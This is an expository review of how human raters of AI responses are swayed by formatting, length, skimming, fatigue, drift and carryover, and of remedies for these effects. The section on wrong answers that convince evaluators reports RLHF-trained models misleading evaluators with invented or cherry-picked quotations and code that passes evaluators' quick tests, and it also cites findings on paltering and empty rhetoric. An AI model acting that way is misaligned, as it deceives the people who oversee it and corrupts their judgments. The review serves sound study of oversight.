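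Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Of the five kinds of formatting they measured, bold text had the strongest link with winning. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the model and the other formatting. Also adjusting for length and language reduced this to 11%, which turns an even contest into roughly 53% against 47%. A response that was longer by one standard deviation had 8% higher odds.

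The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in conversations with several turns. People who spend longer with the responses may rely less on what stands out, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Responses with a more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds of winning. Voters can notice vocabulary only by reading, which suggests that many read at least part of the text.

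Raters can prefer longer responses even when those responses are worse in ways that matter. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, the preferred responses were systematically longer and tended to be weaker on the qualities most important for safety.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the early reference on confident tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that people often approve flawed responses that sound assertive. They also tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers more convincing.

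Fluency was once a useful cue because older chatbots often wrote badly, but it now does little to distinguish good responses from bad ones. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) examined 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and found a single minor typo. But 14% of the responses contradicted or ignored something said earlier, and 12% lacked common sense. A rater who relied on fluency would have missed nearly all of these faults. Zilinskas and colleagues found that readability measures added little to their analysis of the Compar:IA votes once they had accounted for the other features.

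The position of an option can affect people's choices without their knowledge. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Arena votes show little sign of this effect. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) reports that, in 128,000 votes, the left-hand response won 34% of the time and the right-hand one 35%, with the rest ties or rejections of both. The split could still be even if some voters favoured the left and others favoured the right. Position does the least harm of the five, because a platform can randomise the order. A rater who always picks the left-hand response then adds random error to the labels, but doesn't cause the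 reward model to learn a false preference.

### Skimming without a financial reason

Skimming has causes other than pay and deadlines. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues asked six graduate students to compare AI responses to coding tasks from the viewpoint of an imagined user, such as a beginner. Each student judged 12 pairs on seven qualities, which took about an hour. The students were volunteers, so they gained no money by rushing.

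In interviews afterwards, the students called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive". Several said they sometimes skimmed parts of especially long responses and relied on heuristics to decide which was better. The researchers had already removed pairs with overly long responses, so paid raters may face longer ones. Six people are too few to show how common skimming is, but their admissions are believable because they had no obvious reason to invent them.

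The students agreed with one another 94% of the time on ordinary prompts and 40% of the time on personalised ones, which tended to produce longer responses. If they had all used the same shortcut on the long responses, agreement should have stayed high. They may have used different shortcuts, or struggled to imagine what the user would want. Only eight pairs had personalised prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call those results inconclusive.

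A written justification may not reveal that a rater skimmed. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare pairs of AI responses and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response, which contained factual errors, as "specific and accurate".

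People also miss swaps between photographs of faces they have just looked at, so Wu's participants may have read the responses and still missed the swap. But the experiment shows how easily people produce reasons for a choice they didn't make. A rater who picked a response for its length could likewise justify the choice by praising something else in it.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

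Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answer. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, although an average reader would need about 15 minutes just to read it. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it.

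The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The researchers had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in practice, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. They sampled 250 questions for each task. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

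Evaluators earned $3 for a correct reading judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming judgments, they earned $1 to $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they said they were. An evaluator who was 50% sure about a program would average $5 by claiming certainty but earn $2 by admitting doubt. Stated confidence is therefore poor evidence of what evaluators believed, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating it as a probability.

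The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments and once with one built from arena votes. For programming, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembled the checks evaluators made in a pilot. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers to questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and how often they misjudged answers overall.

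| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the study's main results, wrong approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading dataset, QuALITY, and by 18.3 points on the programming dataset, APPS. The overall approval rate also rose by 6 to 14 points, although the answers became barely more accurate. In the first reading condition, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

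Evaluators' shortcuts missed the trained models' errors. On the reading task, the original model's arguments often supported one answer and then the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model's arguments consistently supported its wrong answers, with invented or selectively chosen quotations. On the programming task, evaluators often first looked for code likely to crash on unusual inputs, but the trained model made fewer such mistakes. Its code was also harder to follow, so evaluators depended more on their own simple tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the dataset's tests.

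Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so their experiment doesn't show how time pressure affected the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). The rise in wrong approvals therefore came from the answers, not from less time or effort. With an hour per answer, evaluators might have caught most of the errors or been fooled nearly as often. They also judged one answer at a time as right or wrong, whereas a preference label requires choosing between two responses that may both be acceptable.

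### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training probably produced much of the effect. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before it reached the model. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Wen told them that people in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but they reply that those people had other help in judging the arguments.

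Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with arena votes. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original pattern.

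They found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun the other two training conditions or repeat the human study. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. But whatever made the model persuasive, people with three minutes per answer still approved about two-thirds of its wrong answers on the reading task. For preference labelling, that result matters more than the claim about RLHF, because raters also have to judge persuasive text without time to check it all.

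*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the broader concern about RLHF but does not replicate the experiment. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, the training also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Since vague wording increased too, a confident tone is only part of what wins approval.

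### When length is a fair sign of quality

Choosing the longer response is sometimes right, because it may answer more of the question. In legal work, for example, a better memo often covers more exceptions and details. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task they took on, the 51 practising lawyers either compared three documents in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts.

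The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score. Comparisons favoured the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubrics. The lawyers can't have read everything closely in the time they spent on a comparison. In half of the comparisons, one document was at least about 600 words longer than the other, and those extra words alone take two and a half minutes to read. However, each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers had less to read the second time.

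But the lawyers can't simply have picked the longer document either. The longer document had the higher intended quality in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing it would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model write new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again, and the share of choices for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

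If length helped the excellent document in the first round as much as it hurt in the second, and nothing else changed, then

before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

*L* is the part of the preference associated with length, and *Q* is the rest. Solving gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length is associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance (not the advantage over rubrics). This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. Some of the 66% could also be fair credit for better work, because the new versions may have contained more useful analysis as well as more words.

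A researcher can separate fair from unfair use of length by changing length and content independently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with AI judges, and the same test would work on human raters. In some pairs, the longer response added words but no new facts. In others, the longer response was complete and the shorter one had been cut off. A judge that relies only on length picks the longer response in both cases, while one that relies only on quality picks it only when the shorter one is incomplete. Three of the AI judges nearly always chose the complete response but also tended to favour padding, so they used length both fairly and unfairly.

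Researchers working with existing votes can instead adjust for quality. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI model score the accuracy of every response from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy and 13 other features, including length, formatting and tone, affect votes. Accuracy mattered most, but style did too. This method can't fully settle whether voters use length fairly, because a response can be accurate without being complete. About 40% of the responses scored 10, and some of those may have answered far more of the question than others.

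A vendor could look for the same pattern in its golden questions. Suppose the longer response is better in 70 of 100 questions, and a careful rater gets 90% right.

| How the rater chooses | Right when the longer response is better | Right when the shorter response is better | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads carefully every time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Reads half the time and otherwise guesses | 70% | 70% | 70% |
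| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 0% | 70% |

A rater who guesses and one who always picks the longer response can have the same overall accuracy, but splitting the questions by whether the longer response is better tells them apart. An experiment with randomly assigned time limits could use the same split. If tighter limits reduced accuracy mainly when the shorter response was better, time pressure would be making raters rely more on length.

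### Remedies in the task and the interface

Shorter excerpts would give raters less to read, but may omit information they need to judge a response. The shortened passages in the dispute over Wen and colleagues' training are an extreme case, since only about one in eight still contained enough information to answer the question. Excerpts probably work best for narrow questions, such as which of two paragraphs explains a point more clearly, and they work badly for judging whether a response is complete.

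Separate fact-checking would remove the slowest part of the rater's job. If five raters each spend three minutes checking the same claim, the vendor pays for 15 minutes of work that one checker could do in three. A checker could also have caught the invented quotations in the reading task by searching the passage for them. Real but misleading quotations and subtle errors of logic would be harder to catch. And if the checker makes a mistake, all five raters may repeat it, which a majority vote can't correct.

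A platform can also weaken some surface heuristics directly, by showing both responses as plain text or randomising their order. Plain text removes bold type as a cue, but also the tables and lists that help the reader. Correcting for style after collecting the labels has a similar drawback. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the Compar:IA ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. The adjusted rankings did not clearly match outside measures of ability better than the original, perhaps because the adjustment also removed signs of real quality.

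Rubrics direct attention to specific qualities, so in theory they should reduce reliance on length. In JudgmentBench, scoring with rubrics took more than twice as long as making comparisons, and the results matched the intended quality order less well. When Yang and colleagues compared documents of different quality on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the results were ties, so the criteria often missed the intended differences. Other rubrics might do better. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide a comparison instead of adding up its scores, which could keep some of the speed of comparisons while reminding raters what to look for. But a rater who has already formed an overall impression may let it influence their judgment on every criterion, a problem known as the halo effect.

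AI assistance can point raters to faults they would otherwise miss. Mendonça and colleagues asked five people to rate chatbot responses, then showed them a list of problems GPT-4 had found and let them revise their scores. The average correlation between each person's scores and the group average rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the correlation with GPT-4's scores, which the raters didn't see, rose from 0.73 to 0.82. People changed their scores only when GPT-4 had listed a problem, and they usually lowered them. But the higher agreement doesn't prove the scores became more accurate, because everyone saw the same list. In a separate check, people judged 86% of GPT-4's findings correct, so a rater who accepts them all will accept some false alarms.

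*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, reduces this risk by asking raters to choose between two responses before they see an AI analysis. The analysis helps them compare the responses but doesn't judge privacy or relevance, and they may revise their choice after reading it. A vendor that kept both the first and final choices could measure how often the analysis changed raters' minds and have an expert check whether the changes were improvements. The second step takes extra time, so adding it without raising the AET would give raters a reason to rush the first.

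## Fatigue within a session and drift over weeks

At least five processes can make a rater's labels change over a shift or over several months:

- Learning makes raters faster and usually more accurate as they get used to the instructions.
- Tiredness builds up during continuous work and eases with rest.
- Boredom comes from repetition, and a change of task can relieve it even without rest.
- A rater's personal standard can shift. Someone who has read 300 responses full of bold headings may start to dislike them.
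- The items can change while the rater judges exactly as before.

Changes in the items are easy to mistake for changes in the rater. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As its models improved, raters called more pairs nearly equal and reported fewer strong preferences. Bored raters might have produced the same pattern. At least two other things changed over the same period, as Meta added longer conversations and its raters became more efficient with practice.

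### Telling the causes apart

If a vendor shuffles the comparisons, the late ones are on average as hard as the early ones, so a trend in one rater's labels probably comes from the rater rather than the comparisons. But shuffling only within each week's batch doesn't make the weeks comparable, because one week's batch may be harder than another's.

Hidden repeats, where the rater judges an earlier comparison again without being told, remove the problem because the item is identical. But people often change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

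Drift therefore shows up as an imbalance in the changes. Suppose a rater changes 60 of 200 repeated labels. If 30 changes switch to the longer response and 30 to the shorter one, the rater is merely inconsistent. If 50 switch to the longer response and 10 to the shorter one, the rater has drifted towards length.

Timestamps show whether a rater's labels change over a session or over weeks. They are less useful for separating tiredness from boredom, because both grow during a session. Switching the rater to a different task without a rest is a better way to tell the two apart.

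| Cause | Usual course | Effect on hidden repeats | After a night's rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Fast at first, then levels off | Later labels are more accurate | Remains |
| Tiredness | Grows during a session | Later labels are less reliable | Eases |
| Boredom | Grows with repetition | Later labels are less reliable | May return quickly |
| Shifting standard | Gradual or sudden | Changes favour one direction | Usually remains |
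| Changing items | Follows the supply of comparisons | None | No effect |

The time between a comparison and its repeat also affects what the repeat can detect. Repeating a morning comparison late in the afternoon can reveal fatigue, while a shift in standards may take weeks to appear.

Detecting a small change takes many repeats. If self-consistency starts at 68%, a vendor needs about 560 repeats in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. A rater who does 40 comparisons a day would spend 14 days on each period's repeats. The test is more practical for a whole workforce, since 100 raters would need only six repeats each per period.

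Language testers use a similar check. *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013) had raters rescore answers from an earlier sitting of an English test to see whether the scoring standard had changed. A developer could likewise keep a fixed set of comparisons and mix some into every month's work. Unlike golden questions, these comparisons need no right answer.

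Without such a set, even large datasets are hard to interpret. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots in commercial use, reward models trained on earlier batches predicted only about 55–60% of choices in later batches of static chats. Either new items or a change in the raters' standards could explain this. Adding later batches to the training data barely reduced accuracy on the earlier ones, which is mild evidence that the raters hadn't reversed their standards.

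### Three raters and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a steep decline in agreement over ten weeks. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets, then labelled seven batches of 500, for the university's standard hourly pay. The labelling tool timestamped every label.

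Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa over the whole dataset was 0.76, which is excellent by a common convention, so anyone who saw only that figure would have missed the decline.

The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in the practice batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two raters, who also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch on. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot", with raters repeating a label without considering each tweet.

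Speed didn't explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Tweets that divided the raters took about as long to label as tweets they agreed on. Tweet length also mattered little, with a kappa of about 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest.

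The strongest predictor was how close together in time the three raters had labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches but more than 20 days in the seventh, probably because coursework and exams interrupted the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly.

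The three students reached the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, which would be unlikely if they were working independently. They had no access to one another's labels in the tool, but they may have worked side by side and discussed the tweets. If so, their early agreement was artificially high, and some of the later fall happened because those discussions stopped.

The longer runs are ambiguous as well. In the released dataset, 43% of tweets were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If such tweets come in random order and each label depends only on the tweet, then

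average run = 1 / (1 − (0.43² + 0.42² + 0.15²)) ≈ 1.6

So a careful rater would produce an average run between the early and late figures. With only 65 practice tweets, chance could put the average between about 1.3 and 2.0, which makes the starting point unreliable. A shifting standard could also lengthen the runs. If a rater began to call many negative tweets neutral, and the mix became 60% neutral, 28% negative and 12% positive, the average run would be 1.8 however closely the rater read. The raters did disagree most about the boundary between negative and neutral.

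The increase in runs was statistically significant for two raters, so something about their labelling, or about the tweets, probably changed. Tiredness from long sessions is an unlikely cause. At nine seconds a label, a batch of 500 tweets takes an hour and a quarter, and the students took more and longer rests in the later batches, when agreement was lowest. Lost interest or diverging standards fit better, but the study had no hidden repeats to distinguish between them. It also covered only three students at one university, all with the same exam calendar, so it can't show how common such a decline is. It is good evidence, though, that agreement can fall a long way while the overall figure still looks acceptable.

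In preference labelling, a check for runs of identical labels would mainly catch raters who keep clicking one side. The image-generation project *SIPO* (2025) discarded labels for this pattern. If the platform randomises the sides and doesn't allow ties, a careful rater picks the left-hand response about half the time, so runs average two labels. The average is the same for a rater who always picks the longer response, so to catch that shortcut a vendor would have to count consecutive choices of the longer response.

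### Raters who stayed much the same

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) combined hidden repeats with random order in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the researchers each read 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers and judged whether each use annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 of the early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

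One rater kept the same label on 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other on 67. The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, so there was no sign of drift in either direction. The first rater's share of "annoying" labels also showed no trend after the first fifth of the items. The other rater's share was flat within each batch but rose between batches, from 5.6% to 10.0% of the uses in 2026 papers.

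The hidden repeats could not have caught that jump, because each repeat came in the same batch as the original. The rate rose from about 14 in 252 uses to 40 in 400, a difference that chance would produce roughly one time in 20. If the jump was real, a change of standard between days explains it better than tiredness, which should have caused a trend within each batch. The second batch also contained a larger share of recent papers, and the mix of items can shift a rater's standard.

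The first rater reported growing more sensitive to the phrase and, in a set labelled later, found 17.9% of uses in 2026 papers annoying, up from about 11.5%. So a rater can look stable for two batches and still change afterwards. Both raters were experienced researchers judging single sentences in their own study, so they had more reason to stay attentive than most paid raters do.

The largest study of stability is by Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. They examined about nine million labels from Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. The data covered three to nine months. For workers who completed at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work, accuracy barely moved:

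| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per answer to under 3.4, without becoming less accurate.

Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers' accuracy was stable because they did only what the requester demanded. They randomly required 1,134 workers to get either 70% or 96% of known-answer questions right, and showed some of them their scores. The threshold affected who kept working much more than how carefully they worked. Workers who could see that they needed only 70% averaged 93.6%, although a rater who cared only about pay would have aimed just above the threshold. Of the 267 who could see that they needed 96%,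 200 stopped working once their score fell below it.

These results are reassuring about drift over months but are weaker evidence about tiredness within a day, because Hata and colleagues compared the beginning and end of each worker's time on the task. A worker who was accurate every morning and careless every evening could score the same at both ends. Their workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, which a rater with a quota or a fixed shift can't do.

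A decline in effort may not show up in accuracy, either. About 7% of the workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions fell back on stock phrases that were true of almost any picture. It is similarly hard to detect when a rater starts defaulting to the longer response, because most of the individual labels look reasonable.

### The early speed-up

Learning can hide fatigue, because learning raises accuracy while fatigue lowers it. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, studied 44 computer science students in Germany and Turkey who labelled tweets about a 2016 US presidential debate. The students' labelling times fell quickly over roughly the first 25 tweets and then levelled off.

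To keep fatigue out of the analysis, Räbiger and colleagues used only the first 50 tweets each student labeled. They trained simple prediction models on the labels and treated better predictions as a sign of more reliable labels. Models trained on easy tweets did up to 6% better than those trained on difficult ones, but only when the labels came from after the first 25 tweets. The earliest labels may have been so noisy that difficulty made no visible difference.

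Räbiger and colleagues cite studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session, while Abdulmumin and colleagues cite research in which performance declined as sessions went on. Both can be right if learning has the larger effect in short sessions and tiredness has the larger effect in long ones. A vendor that compares only the first hour with the last might then find no difference, even though accuracy rose and fell in between.

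If raters also need about 25 comparisons to settle in when responses are long, the learning period would last about five hours at 12 minutes per comparison. A vendor could treat those comparisons as paid practice or have a second rater relabel them.

### Vigilance and decision fatigue

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for up to two hours, looking for rare moments when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Some think that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, while others blame boredom, since almost nothing happens. In many such experiments, people also become less willing to report a signal, which reflects a stricter standard more than worse perception.

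A rater looking for one false date in two long, fluent responses has a similar job, and may stop noticing such errors well before the end of a shift. But comparing responses mostly involves reading and weighing them, which keeps the rater busier than watching a clock does. The decrement therefore predicts missed errors better than it predicts the overall quality of preference labels.

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions makes later ones worse, or pushes people towards the easiest option. The best-known evidence for it is a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

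In the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the cases were not in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win parole, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner added in 2016 that favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break could produce part of the pattern without being tired. These criticisms make the size of the reported effect hard to believe, though they don't rule out some fatigue. A preference dataset has the same weakness if raters choose their own tasks or leave the longest comparisons until last.

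A related theory, that self-control draws on a limited store of energy, also did badly in replication. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. These results don't rule out fatigue in raters. Hata and colleagues cite research linking sustained work to slower reactions and poorer decisions, including a US Air Force study in which airmen's performance kept getting worse during long compulsory shifts. Researchers disagree about whether a few hours of ordinary decisions are enough to cause a large change.

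### Breaks, task rotation and session limits

Short breaks have a clearer effect on how long people work than on how well they work. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, gave Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour's worth of one of three tasks. Some workers had occasional breaks with a comic, some had a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and some had no breaks. Each combination had 30 workers, with pay adjusted to be equal. The regression estimates imply these changes in the amount of work completed, compared with no breaks:

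| Task | Game breaks | Comic breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times as much | 4.6 times as much |
| Merging database entries | No clear effect | 2.8 times as much |
| Identifying images | About half as much | No clear effect |

Accuracy and speed improved slightly, but the changes were not statistically significant. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a similar result from a later experiment by Dai and colleagues. Occasional games and cartoons kept workers on the job longer and made them respond faster, while quality held steady.

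Rating articles is the closest of the three tasks to comparing long responses, so breaks might also keep preference raters working longer. But if a comic keeps a tired rater working for another hour, the extra labels may be the worst of the session.

SIPO let its raters take breaks as needed during 200 comparisons and shuffled the comparisons for each group. Voluntary breaks depend on people knowing when they need to rest. Hata and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed, recovered only partly and performed worse after their breaks. Raters on a piece rate also lose income whenever they stop, so a scheduled, paid break is more likely to give them enough rest.

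Task rotation moves raters between kinds of work, for example from coding comparisons to creative writing, mainly to reduce boredom. The break experiments support it only indirectly, because they offered entertainment instead of a second labelling task. However, raters have to recall a different set of instructions after each switch. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of switching made the game less effective when workers were merging database entries. Rotating once or twice a day would probably be better than switching every few comparisons. It would also stop the longest comparisons from always falling at the end of the shift.

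There is little evidence on how long a preference labelling session should last. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters picked a winner, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale and by 0.03 when they used the paper's own labelling format. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the first figure would mean a loss of 32 percentage points in four hours. But each format had only five raters, so individual differences could account for much of the gap between formats. Comparisons also took less than a minute on average, and raters might tire at a different rate when judging long responses.

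Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that takes fatigue into account when it assigns work. Mortágua simulated the labellers and assumed that fatigue reduced their performance by 2% or 4%, so the study can't help a vendor set a work limit.

A study from language testing has a better design. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four schedules as they scored about 14,000 spoken answers. The schedules differed both in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked on a task without a break. This distinction matters because a vendor can add breaks without shortening the working day.

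A vendor could run the same kind of experiment on preference labels by randomly assigning raters to take a break every one, two or four hours, with the same total hours and hourly pay. It would shuffle the comparisons and repeat some of the first hour's comparisons in the last hour. If the repeated labels shifted towards longer or better-formatted responses only in the four-hour group, the vendor would have good reason to shorten the sessions.

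## How one judgment affects the next

Even a well-rested rater may judge a comparison differently because of the one just before it, an effect called carryover. Carryover can move the current label towards the previous one (assimilation), so that a response scores higher after a high score, or away from it (contrast), so that the same response scores lower. It acts from one item to the next, unlike the drift in standards that builds up over weeks.

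*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) describes the usual explanations. One is anchoring, in which the rater starts from the last score and adjusts it too little, much as workers judged fair pay against the amount they had been offered. Anchoring produces assimilation, which pulls a label towards the previous one. Contrast pushes it away, because an excellent response changes the rater's sense of what is normal and makes an average one look poor. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar answers is due to end, also pushes the label away from the previous one. A rater who has picked the left-hand response four times in a row may expect the next winner to be on the right, although the chance is still one half if the platform randomises the sides. Mathur and colleagues cite research that found this fallacy in the decisions of loan officers,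 asylum judges and baseball umpires.

### The regression test

To measure carryover, researchers put the items in random order and fit an equation that predicts each label from the previous label and the current item's quality:

current label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × quality + random error

The quality measure usually comes from experts or from the average of many raters' labels. If β1 is zero, the previous label has no effect on the current one. A positive β1 indicates assimilation, and a negative one indicates contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

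Suppose a rater scores responses from 0 to 100, with β0 = 10, β1 = 0.1 and β2 = 0.8. A response of quality 60 gets 10 + 9 + 48 = 67 after a score of 90, but 10 + 3 + 48 = 61 after a score of 30. Carryover accounts for the entire six-point difference.

The random order matters because quality measures are imperfect. If a platform shows all of one model's responses together, a high previous label suggests that the current response is good too, and β1 picks up whatever the quality measure missed. Let *r* be the correlation in true quality between neighbouring items, and let *e* and *u* be the error variances of the rater's labels and of the quality measure, as fractions of the variance in true quality. With no carryover at all, the regression gives

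β1 = (*r* × *u*) / ((1 + *e*) × (1 + *u*) − *r*²)

If all three are 0.5, β1 is 0.125, which looks like assimilation. In random order, *r* and β1 are both zero. Pooling raters can also falsely suggest assimilation, because a generous rater's previous and current labels will both be high. To address this, Mathur and colleagues adjusted for each worker's usual answers.

A single coefficient can also hide two opposite effects. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) had 25 students rate the attractiveness of 80 faces, twice each, on a scale of 1 to 8. Their regression included both the student's rating of the previous face and that face's average rating from a separate group. Each extra point in the student's previous rating raised the next rating by 0.21, while each extra point in the previous face's average rating lowered it by 0.23. Students rated a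 face about 1.1 points higher for each extra point in its average rating, so the two effects almost exactly cancelled. A simple comparison of ratings given after attractive and unattractive faces would have shown almost no difference.

Further experiments suggested that the two effects have different causes. When Huang and colleagues told students the previous item's value, the contrast effect disappeared but assimilation only weakened. Assimilation also weakened when students spoke their ratings instead of pressing a key. The researchers concluded that contrast comes from perceiving the previous item, while assimilation comes mainly from anchoring on the previous answer and partly from repeating the same key press.

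### Carryover in labelling work

Mathur and colleagues ran the regression test on several existing datasets. In one, workers read about two events and chose which had happened first, a choice between two options that somewhat resembles a preference label. After excluding workers who gave every item the same label, the researchers found β1 = −0.51. In a logistic regression, this implies that a worker who would otherwise be equally likely to give either label repeats the previous one about 44% of the time instead of 50%. The effect was smaller when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another (β1 = −0.19, or about 48%).

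Scores for machine translations showed assimilation instead. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each of 100 translations kept the original meaning. After the researchers put all workers' scores on a common scale, β1 was 0.030 for the most reliable workers and 0.192 for those whose work had failed the quality checks. Among the reliable workers, β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last third. These workers may have needed time to settle on how to use the slider. Tiredness would more likely have increased the effect.

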